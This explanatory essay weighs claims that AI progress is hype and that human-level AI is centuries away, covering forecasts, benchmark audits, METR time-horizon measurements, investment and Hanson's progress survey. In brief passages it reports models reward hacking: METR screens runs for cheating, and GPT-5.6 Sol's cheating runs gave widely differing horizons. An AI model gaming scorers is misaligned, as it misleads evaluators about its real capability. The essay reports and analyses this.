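# Claims that AI progress is driven by hype and that human-level AI is centuries away

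## Who says AI is mostly hype and centuries away, and what exactly do they claim?

Researchers have disagreed since the 1950s about how soon machines will match human thinking. One sceptical position is that recent progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is mostly hype, and that AI able to do what people can do is centuries away. This position combines several claims that have different supporters and rest on different evidence, and very few people hold all of them.

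### Terms

Human-level AI means AI that can do nearly every cognitive task about as well as a skilled person. Surveys of researchers use a close variant, "high-level machine intelligence", and the industry usually says "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution, whether or not it resembles a human mind. Sceptics sometimes say "large-scale AI", which isn't a standard term. Taken literally, it describes systems that already run in enormous data centres, so the only charitable reading is human-level or transformative AI.

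Forecasts of human-level AI depend on how it is defined. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports two forecasts from a tournament's *superforecasters*, people with a proven record of accurate prediction. They gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, which the organisers defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an economic change just as profound. They gave only a 3.8% chance of transformative AI by 2070, which the organisers defined as a year in which world output exceeds that of every earlier year by more than 15%. AI researchers' forecasts also depend on wording. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 of them about high-level machine intelligence and the full automation of labour, and got very different dates even though the two sound similar.

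A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level. The useful ones define that level and give a probability distribution over dates. In June 2026, the essayist Scott Alexander, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and put a 25% chance on it by 2027. This gives one point in his distribution, and the remaining 75% covers later dates or never.

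AGI timelines also change a lot. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, describes how forecasts shortened early in 2025, after OpenAI released its first "reasoning" models, but had lengthened past their starting point by the end of the year. By August 2026 he was explaining another shift in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, which still gives four reasons why long timelines are possible.

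### The argument in premises

Sceptics are mostly responding to forecasts by particular people. In 2025 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, said that by 2026 or 2027 AI systems would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AGI would probably come before the end of President Trump's term, and Elon Musk was sure that AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* compared these forecasts with a study in which the average expert expected much slower progress.

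Spelled out in full, the sceptical reply has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Hype inflates the apparent progress of AI.
2. Forecasts of early arrival need self-improvement, meaning AI that does the research that produces better AI, and no such machine exists.
3. Earlier predictions of human-level AI failed.
4. AI covers only a small part of the distance to human level in each decade.
5. So human-level AI is centuries away.

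Even if the first three claims are true, they only weaken the case for an early date and don't support a later one. If companies exaggerate their results, those results are weaker evidence of fast progress, but the exaggeration doesn't show how fast progress really is. Failed predictions have the same limit. The economist John Quiggin jokes in the subtitle of *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026) that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is always twenty years away. That is a good reason to distrust people who predict it in twenty years, but not a reason to predict it in two hundred.

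The "centuries" in the conclusion depend almost entirely on the fourth premise, the only one that yields a number. If a field covers a twentieth of the distance in a decade, it needs two centuries to cover all of it, provided that the pace holds and that somebody can measure the distance. Critics of AI hype discuss this premise the least.

### What the named sceptics assert

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of large language models (the text-trained systems behind chatbots), says artificial general intelligence (AGI) will not arrive this decade. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that AGI was five to ten years away. A few months later, he told a Stanford audience that it might come in 2030, give or take a year. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, Marcus (2026) agreed completely with the January estimate and added that AGI is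 not even close. He also shares Hassabis's very demanding definition of AGI as a system with every cognitive capability humans have, including the ability to produce a theory like general relativity or a whole new genre of art. Hassabis would also require athletic control of a body.

Marcus says "not this decade", but he also endorses someone who expected AGI between 2031 and 2036. He may have been endorsing the reasons more than the range, since he offers no dates of his own beyond ruling out the 2020s. He also doesn't treat people with short timelines as frauds. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, Marcus disagreed about the timing but still found the account "disconcerting (and plausible)". Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* reprints the passage.

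Missing a deadline this decade doesn't on its own make "centuries away" more likely relative to "later this century", though people often treat "not this decade" as a step towards "centuries". For example, a forecaster might give 30% to human-level AI by the end of 2030, 50% to the rest of the century and 20% to some time after 2100 or never. If 2031 arrives without it, the last two shares scale up to about 71% and 29%. Both have grown by the same factor, so the odds between them are still five to two. Changing those odds takes evidence about how much work remains.

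Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, believes that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, a view he still held in September 2026. This claim alone does not imply a date for human-level AI, which would also depend on how long it takes to find a better method.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, instead doubt that AI will change ordinary life quickly. Narayanan restated their view in a July 2026 keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He granted that AI capabilities in software engineering and AI research are advancing very rapidly, but argued that no milestone in a company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. He said the "normal technology" picture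 holds unless some discontinuity such as self-improvement breaks it. In the meantime, he wants people to build skills that complement AI.

Their opponents read the position as a stronger one. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* attributes to Narayanan and Kapoor the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, perhaps taking decades because people worry about safety, and that strict speed limits constrain AI progress. The main disagreement is over the gap between having a capability and using it everywhere. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander expects that in most of the futures he considers, superhuman AI will exist before roughly human-level AI has finished spreading through the economy. Slow adoption is compatible with early invention, so someone could accept that offices and hospitals will take thirty years to reorganise and still expect human-level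 AI to exist in a laboratory within ten.

### The case against the term AGI

The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender reject the question of how far away human-level AI is. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), they call AGI a vague term for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance. They first point out that definitions of AGI vary. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has said he has no one-sentence definition. A leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined it as a system that can generate $100 billion in profit. In their view, the definitions mostly follow the business interests of whoever writes them.

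They also argue that belief in AGI leads people to mistake a program that is good at one thing, predicting words from other words, for something that can do science by itself or fill gaps in social services. They cite California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who suggested that AI could help solve traffic and homelessness, and Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, who said AGI would take care of climate change. They connect the promise of AGI to large commitments of public and private money and to a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the US House of Representatives passed in 2025.

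An essay in Prospect in autumn 2026 described AGI as a grab-bag of whichever human abilities look technically achievable and commercially useful, and called this mix scientifically meaningless as an account of human intelligence. Julian Togelius, a professor at New York University, regards AGI as a convenient fiction, according to the university's *AGI's ETA*.

Hanna and Bender are right that definitions of AGI conflict, and their complaint is fair against anyone who gives a date for AGI without defining it. But forecasting questions can use more precise terms. The tournament organisers asked about cheap substitutes for human labour and a jump in world output, which will or won't happen regardless of what anyone calls them. The argument also doesn't support the "centuries" claim, because if "AGI" refers to nothing in particular, a forecast that it is three hundred years away is as empty as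 a forecast of three years.

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a related but more substantive objection. He argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can only know what it has learned from observation and experiment. He concludes that we shouldn't place animals, people and an all-knowing machine on a single scale of rising intelligence. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that the series will eventually surpass people. He assumes that the series will continue, which is part of what's in dispute. But Pinker's argument counts mainly against an all-knowing machine. It hardly shows that human-level AI is far off, since people are also mechanisms that are good at some things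 and bad at others.

### Robin Hanson and the figure of centuries

Few people say "centuries". The main one is Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who spent nine years in AI research after reading about the impressive demonstrations of 1983. In 2012 he estimated from AI researchers' own assessments of progress that human-level AI was at least a century away, and maybe many centuries. He still thought so in September 2019, and AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* gives his estimate as at least a century and perhaps several. Bergal (2019), in *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI*, noted that this was much longer than the fifty years AI researchers were giving.

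Hanson responded to the fifty-year estimate by saying that researchers contradict themselves when the question is reworded. He said their dates for when most people will lose their jobs are about twice as far off as their dates for when computers will be able to do nearly everything. He also thought the boom of the 2010s resembled earlier ones, which were also driven by impressive demonstrations.

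Hanson's more interesting argument is about what he calls lumpiness, or whether progress comes in a few large advances or many small ones. If human-level AI arrives in a single leap, at an unpredictable moment, after two centuries on average, then each year, including the next, carries a one in two hundred chance, which is enough to worry about. If it instead arrives through thousands of small advances, the total time will stay close to the average, and a field that is only halfway there has almost no chance of finishing in the next five years. Hanson thinks innovation comes mostly through small advances. He notes that the best locomotives have improved fairly smoothly since the 1800s, and that the few most-cited academic papers take a small share of all citations. The reasoning is sound, but it doesn't show how far the field has come, and for that Hanson relied on the judgement of researchers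 with long experience.

Hanson later gave a date in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, written when the text generator GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news. The editors had asked about a machine that matches or exceeds most humans in every intellectual domain. His median estimate was roughly 2150, a bit more than a century away and at the low end of what he had said in 2019. He allowed wide uncertainty, but was "pretty sure" it wouldn't happen within thirty years and offered to bet on that. His evidence this time was that the world economy pays human workers far more than machines, machines far more than computers, and computers far more than AI, and that the AI share had long been tiny and slow to rise.

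Hanson also forecasts in the same piece that once human-level AI is as cheap to rent as a human worker, the world economy will double every few months, compared with about every fifteen years now. He expects this upheaval in the next century. Narayanan, by contrast, doubts that AI will upend the economy suddenly and says little about the far future.

He has a second and quite separate route to a delay of centuries. In Overcoming Bias' *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, a post on his own blog, he assumes that innovation keeps pace with the size of the world economy, and that falling fertility will make the population, and then the economy, shrink in about thirty years. If the economy had been doubling every *D* years and then halves every *H* years, all the output of the long decline equals what continued growth would have produced in

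*T* = *D* × log₂(1 + *H*/*D*) years.

With *D* at 23.9 and *H* at 60, *T* is about 43. Adding the thirty years before the peak gives roughly 73 more years' worth of innovation at the familiar pace, and other plausible fertility rates give 58 to 92. After that, innovation stops, possibly for many centuries, unless machines have replaced the missing people. Hanson thinks it will be "quite a challenge" to reach human-level AI before then.

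This forecast is unusual because it has human-level AI either arriving within this century's worth of progress or waiting for the population to recover. It also depends heavily on the link between the number of people and the amount of invention. One reader objected under the post that better institutions could support more innovation from far fewer people, which the formula doesn't account for.

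Hanson hasn't published a clear revision since. In *AI is Acceleration*, a February 2026 post on Overcoming Bias, he wrote that recent events had shown little about AI's social impact, and he gave no date for human-level AI. His blog posts that autumn were mostly about cultural drift.

Hardly anyone else has argued under their own name that human-level AI is centuries away. Readers sometimes cite Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who said in 2015 that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ng was talking about what deserves attention now and gave no estimate, though his comparison suggests a very distant prospect.

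The claim that human-level AI will never arrive is also rarer than it looks. Some statements that sound like it are about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the most capable humans. The computer scientist Cal Newport titled an essay *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, and the AI Futures Project says that Narayanan and Kapoor place superintelligence "somewhere between meaningless and impossible". Someone could agree with both statements and still expect AI to match a competent accountant.

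### Doubting the speed and doubting the direction

The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) offers a useful way to sort these positions in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, an essay published on 22 November. He begins with three beliefs common among people who work on AI and AI safety. The first is that within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, which will speed up progress dramatically. The second is that this process will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human at virtually every cognitive task. The third is that those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive, whereas electricity took decades. He points out that each belief combines a direction with a speed and a scale.

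Williams leans towards what he calls responsible AI scepticism, and he counts Pinker and Narayanan among its adherents. Responsible sceptics accept that capabilities are improving rapidly. They don't dismiss current systems as fancy auto-complete, confidently predict that the technique is about to hit a wall, or assume that human abilities rest on something mysterious that no machine could reproduce. That last assumption is the usual reason for claiming that human-level AI will never arrive. Responsible sceptics instead doubt how fast and how large the change will be, because expecting the largest and fastest transformation in history within a few years requires extraordinary evidence.

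He then concedes that none of the sceptical arguments he knows is decisive, so a responsible sceptic has to allow that the people with short timelines might be right. He thinks the best of those arguments show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence patchier and the transformation more gradual than believers expect, and give no reason to think AI is heading somewhere different.

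Hanson fits this scheme because he accepts the direction, including an economy that doubles in months, but disagrees about the date by more than a hundred years. Hanna and Bender don't fit it, because they deny that anyone has described the direction at all. In Mounk's *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won't Kill Us*, Williams, a sceptic, told a London audience that he expects a technological revolution at least as large as the industrial one, in a much shorter time.

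## Is AI progress being pushed by hype?

The sceptical argument starts from the claim that hype drives AI progress, by which people usually mean one of two things. Some mean that companies report more progress than they have made. Others accept that the progress is real but think it depends on investors who provide money only because they expect something enormous, so it would stop if they lost faith. The complaint that "AGI" is a marketing term is about a word and isn't relevant to either view. It is hard to hold both views at full strength, because the second assumes that the progress is real.

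### Exaggerated results

There is good evidence that reported results mislead, and some of it comes from AI companies themselves. SWE-bench Verified, long the standard test of programming ability, contains 500 real problems from open-source software and uses automatic tests to check a model's repairs. OpenAI released an audit of the benchmark in February 2026, which The Decoder covered in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which raises scores without any gain in skill. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or a sixth of the benchmark, had faulty tests that rejected correct repairs. Because these two faults affect scores in opposite directions, the audit makes high scores hard to interpret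 but doesn't show that they are too high overall.

In 2026, OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type. The research firm SemiAnalysis screened a popular coding benchmark and flagged nearly half its tasks as broken, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*.

Scores also depend on the harness, the software that passes information to the model, stores its notes and carries out its actions. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model got 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses features OpenAI designed to manage the model's working memory. OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" the benchmark,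 which is true only with the second harness.

The choice of harness also affects scores on everyday tasks. ShellBench tests AI agents on personal errands that involve emails, calendars and receipts. UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks* reports that Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in one harness and 38.1% in another, and that GPT-6 Astra beat a rival from Anthropic in the first and lost to it in the second. A company that chooses its own harness can raise its score a great deal without improving its model. But the best model scored about 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 when the test came out in March 2026, and a sceptic who discounts the 99.9% score still has to explain the rise to 62.7% in six months.

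Measures of output are also easy to inflate. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*. A company that counts code could report a gain six times as large as one that counts finished products. But the economists measured how much extra software people produced with AI, which can lag far behind what the models can do.

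In one comparison, OpenAI's own figure for AI progress is fairly close to an outside estimate. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capability index, and OpenAI keeps an internal version of it. On OpenAI's version, the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), while Epoch estimates 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is about a sixth higher, but the two figures cover different periods, so the gap may not be exaggeration.

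### METR's time horizons

Sceptics and believers argue most about a measurement from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit of about thirty people in Berkeley. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, private philanthropies provide most of its funding, and the big AI companies give it free computing credits but no money. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

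METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For the remaining tasks it relies on experts' estimates or on times from its own quality checks. It then runs the AI on each task six times. Reviewers look through suspicious runs for *reward hacking*, which means earning credit by gaming the scorer instead of doing the task. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the human time. If *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* describes how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, the chance of success is

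*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ).

When *t* = *h*, the chance of success is one half, whatever *b* is. A model with *h* at 16 hours and *b* at 1 should succeed on 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, roughly fits this pattern. Its 50% horizon is at least 16 hours, and the technology writer Ramez Naam gives its 80% horizon as four hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

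The 16 hours in a 16-hour horizon refer to how long the tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish several times faster. A model with that horizon can't necessarily replace an employee for two days, because METR's tasks are self-contained, a computer can mark them, and the human times are closer to those of a new hire or freelancer than to those of someone who knows the project.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates up to February 2026, and METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's series with much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) repeats the headline figures from the news site The Information, which are about a working week for GPT-6 Astra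 and a doubling every 3.6 months.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

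A doubling every 3.6 months is about a tenfold increase each year. The individual estimates are much less certain than they look in the table. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the test has few very long tasks, and that METR more often had to guess how long those tasks would take people.

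In June 2026 METR published three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. They differ in how METR scored runs in which the model cheated. Counting those runs as failures gives the lowest figure and counting them as successes gives the highest, so quoting the highest without the lowest would be hype. METR didn't regard any of the three as robust. On tasks longer than eight hours, its reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had counted as successes, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026).

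But these errors have a limited effect on a forecast. The highest of the three figures is 24 times the lowest, which is about four and a half doublings. If METR had been wrong by that whole range, the date at which models reach any given horizon would move by about 16 months on a trend that doubles every 3.6 months. Measurement error could move the date by centuries only if it affected the trend itself.

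The trend has held up fairly well so far. When METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks in January, the new estimates for 14 models generally fell within the old margins of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, redid the calculation in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, including the uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. He couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which might change the doubling time.

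In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian found a different problem, using 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2, but outside that range difficulty rises steadily with length. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. So the progress of 2023 and 2024 is less impressive than the chart suggests, but this doesn't apply to progress since then, which came in the range where difficulty does rise with length.

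Other critics object to METR's whole approach. In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Marcus praises the care that went into METR's problems, most of which METR keeps unpublished so that companies can't train on them. But he thinks human time is the wrong measure of difficulty, and that METR's publicity went far beyond its technical report. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are too artificial because they involve no other agents, seldom limit resources and rarely punish mistakes. He also thinks the human sample is biased and too small. He concludes that the chart reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

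METR's own research supports much of Witkin's first point. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when people judged their work as a whole than when a program marked it. I'd therefore read the chart only as a record of progress on tidy technical work.

 

### Machine-checked mathematics

Mathematical results are much harder to exaggerate when a computer has checked the proofs. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs so that a program can verify every step. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and formulated it fully in Lean. Since then, mathematicians have had thousands of pages of AI-generated proofs to read. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem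 in mathematics* reports that hundreds of long-standing problems have been solved since September.

The largest claim came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's model Claude. He released a short note and about 17 million lines of Lean code. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, states that the zeta function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2. The function is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. In his announcement, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge also claims a proof of the generalised hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions.

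The mathematician James Maynard put the chance that the proof was right at 98 to 99% before anyone had finished checking it, according to *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026). He warned that the checkers also had to confirm that the code proved the intended hypothesis, since a valid proof of a subtly different statement would be worthless. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already described a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

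On 21 November the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, two organisations that support Lean and its library, jointly certified the proof of the classical Riemann hypothesis. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled, the proof used no additional unproven assumptions, and several checking programs built in different ways accepted it. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors. For the proof to be wrong, all of those programs would need bugs that let the same mistake through.

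The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, hasn't decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Nobody, including Alpöge, understands the whole argument yet, and the mathematician Brian Conrad criticised him for releasing a proof he didn't fully understand.

The checks also can't establish how much of the work Claude did. The only evidence is the account that Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, gave in the week Anthropic first sold shares to the public. He says he chose the general approach and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Claude's role could be exaggerated, but not the theorem, which no human mathematician had completely proved in 167 years. As recently as that summer, according to Anthropic, Claude had produced a new result about the zeta function but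 couldn't resolve the hypothesis.

### Who is paying

The second complaint is about money. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital investment in 2025 and planned about $725 billion for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. The 2025 figure comes from the listed companies' results. Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their 2026 plans.

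The AI companies' revenue figures are less solid, because they are unaudited and mostly run rates, which scale recent revenue up to a year. OpenAI's finance chief put its run rate at over $20 billion in 2025, up from $6 billion in 2024. In September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that it was nearly $70 billion. Reuters, citing one source, put Anthropic's above $65 billion at the end of July. If both reports are right, the two companies together bring in about $135 billion a year, less than a fifth of what the four large firms planned to invest. The comparison is rough, because those firms also build data centres for other customers, but it suggests that much of the boom is still funded on expectations of future revenue.

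Customers may also be buying AI in expectation of future returns. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above a billion dollars were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. So AI companies' rising revenue shows that customers want the product, but it is weaker evidence that the product makes them money.

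The Indian Express reports that Wall Street investors study METR's chart for signs that the AI boom is speeding up or tapering off, and that companies compete for higher scores on it. If investors decided the chart was wrong, some AI funding could disappear quickly. AI funding has collapsed before, in periods researchers call AI winters.

It is less clear how much of the progress the money has bought. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power (compute) used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. This is an outside estimate, since companies publish few details. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (2025) that the gains in 2025 had come largely from training that rewards models for correct reasoning, rather than from larger training runs.

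Researchers disagree about what caused the speed-up since then. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Luisa Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and ruled out extra computing power as the source of that company's acceleration. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's help with research, but Anthropic removed much of the supporting evidence from the public version. Outsiders can't settle this yet. It's safest to assume that money matters a great deal, and then ask what would happen without it.

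### If budgets froze

Suppose training compute has been growing fivefold a year, and then investors lose faith and budgets stay constant from year to year. Training compute would keep growing only because the price of compute falls by about 30% a year, which lets the same money buy 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as much as the year before.

If compute grew *g*-fold a year before the freeze and grows *r*-fold a year after it, the growth that used to take *n* years now takes

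*T* = *n* × ln *g* / ln *r* years.

With *g* at 5 and *r* at 1.43, the ratio of the logarithms is about 4.5. Ten years at the old pace would have multiplied compute by nearly ten million, and after the freeze the same increase takes about 45 years. That delay could move a forecast from the 2030s to the 2070s or 2080s, which is still well short of centuries away.

A crash in spending would cause a longer delay than a freeze. If budgets fell by 90% and stayed there, companies would need about six and a half years at the slower rate to make up the tenfold loss, so ten years' growth would take about 52 years in total. The price of compute might also fall more slowly, because chipmakers fund better chips with revenue from the boom. For ten years' growth to take two hundred, improvement in compute per dollar would have to slow to about 8% a year. The end of the hype would therefore cause a delay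 of centuries only if progress in chips slowed drastically as well.

The example also leaves out better methods, which let companies do more with the same compute. Suppose these had been equivalent to tripling compute each year, and kept improving at that rate. Ten years of progress at the earlier combined pace would then take about 19 years instead of 45. But methods would probably improve more slowly too, since researchers need compute for their experiments, so the answer should be between 19 and 45 years.

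Finally, the ten years is an assumption. The freeze multiplies any starting estimate by 4.5, so someone who expected human-level AI to take fifty years at the old pace would now expect it to take 225. But fifty years of fivefold growth a year would multiply compute by about 10³⁵, which nobody is going to build. Someone who thinks human-level AI needs that much compute must believe that present methods won't produce it, which is a different argument from saying that hype drives progress.

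### Scores, revenue and general intelligence

Critics can accept all of this and still argue that neither revenue nor benchmark scores show general intelligence. People pay for plenty of software that isn't intelligent, and a model can pass a test without having the wider ability the test is meant to measure. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that the skill behind the Riemann proof doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming, and that models that solve the hardest problems in mathematics might still struggle to plan a wedding.

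Researchers can test the reply by giving models long, untidy jobs in many fields, and the results so far mostly support the critics. In November 2026 SemiAnalysis released GDPx, which places models in simulated workplaces across eleven fields. In one finance task, the model has to find the facts of a company takeover in about 2,000 files. Under30CEO reports that the best model completed 12% of the work overall, and that nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on ShellBench, which tests everyday errands, but it succeeded in all three attempts on fewer than half of the tasks.

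AI models are particularly weak at judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI for its November update, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, said he wasn't surprised. Users have noticed a similar weakness in ordinary work. Zvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports mostly negative feedback on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which solves extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what its user wanted.

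AI agents are similarly uneven at real work inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents had a success rate of 79% at monitoring training runs but 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. Naam used OpenAI's and Google's internal data to work out how long a task can be before agents' success rate falls below 80%. He got about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's benchmark were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also found that this task length grew far more slowly at OpenAI between June and October than expected from the benchmark trend.

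The critics are right that high scores and high revenue don't amount to general intelligence, and anyone who reads METR's chart as a measure of ordinary work is greatly overestimating AI. How much this delays human-level AI depends on how quickly the gap closes. Naam points out that even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings. Those would take two centuries only if each took almost 29 years.

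OpenAI's own figures show much faster progress than that. In March 2026 its agents completed 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By October they completed 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. The length of task they could complete at a 23% success rate therefore more than doubled in seven months. These figures are self-reported, and OpenAI's researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved. Even if the true doubling time were ten times as long, it would be about six years. Judgement is harder to forecast because METR has only just begun to test it, so there is no trend to extend.

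## How is the figure of several centuries calculated?

The figure comes from a *fractional-progress estimate*. Someone who knows a field estimates how far it has moved towards human level in a given time, as a percentage of the whole distance, and a forecaster calculates when it would reach 100% at that rate. Robin Hanson began collecting such estimates in 2012.

### Hanson's survey

In August 2012 Hanson went back to a conference on uncertainty in AI, a subject he had worked on before leaving the field in 1993. The most impressive demonstration he saw was a program that wrote sentences describing short videos. Human judges rated 601 of its 2,247 sentences (26.7%) as true and 178 (7.9%) as describing an important event. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson called this "actually pretty impressive", given how hard the problem is. He guessed that research on probability had covered 5 to 10% of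 the distance to human ability in the previous twenty years, and that progress had not sped up. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed.

Over the next five years he asked researchers he met at talks and workshops the same question, and about 15 people answered in all. He asked them to judge their field as people had defined it twenty years earlier, so that they couldn't redefine it as whatever had gone well since.

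The table combines Hanson's notes with AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*. The last column uses simple arithmetic to give the year each subfield would reach human level if its average pace never changed.

| Asked | Researcher | Subfield | Share covered in 20 years | Pace | Human level at constant pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Hanson and a few others | Probability | 5–10% | steady | 2192–2392 |
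| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | steady | 2392 |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | steady | 2192 |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | under 1% | no answer | after 3990 |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | no answer | 2093 |
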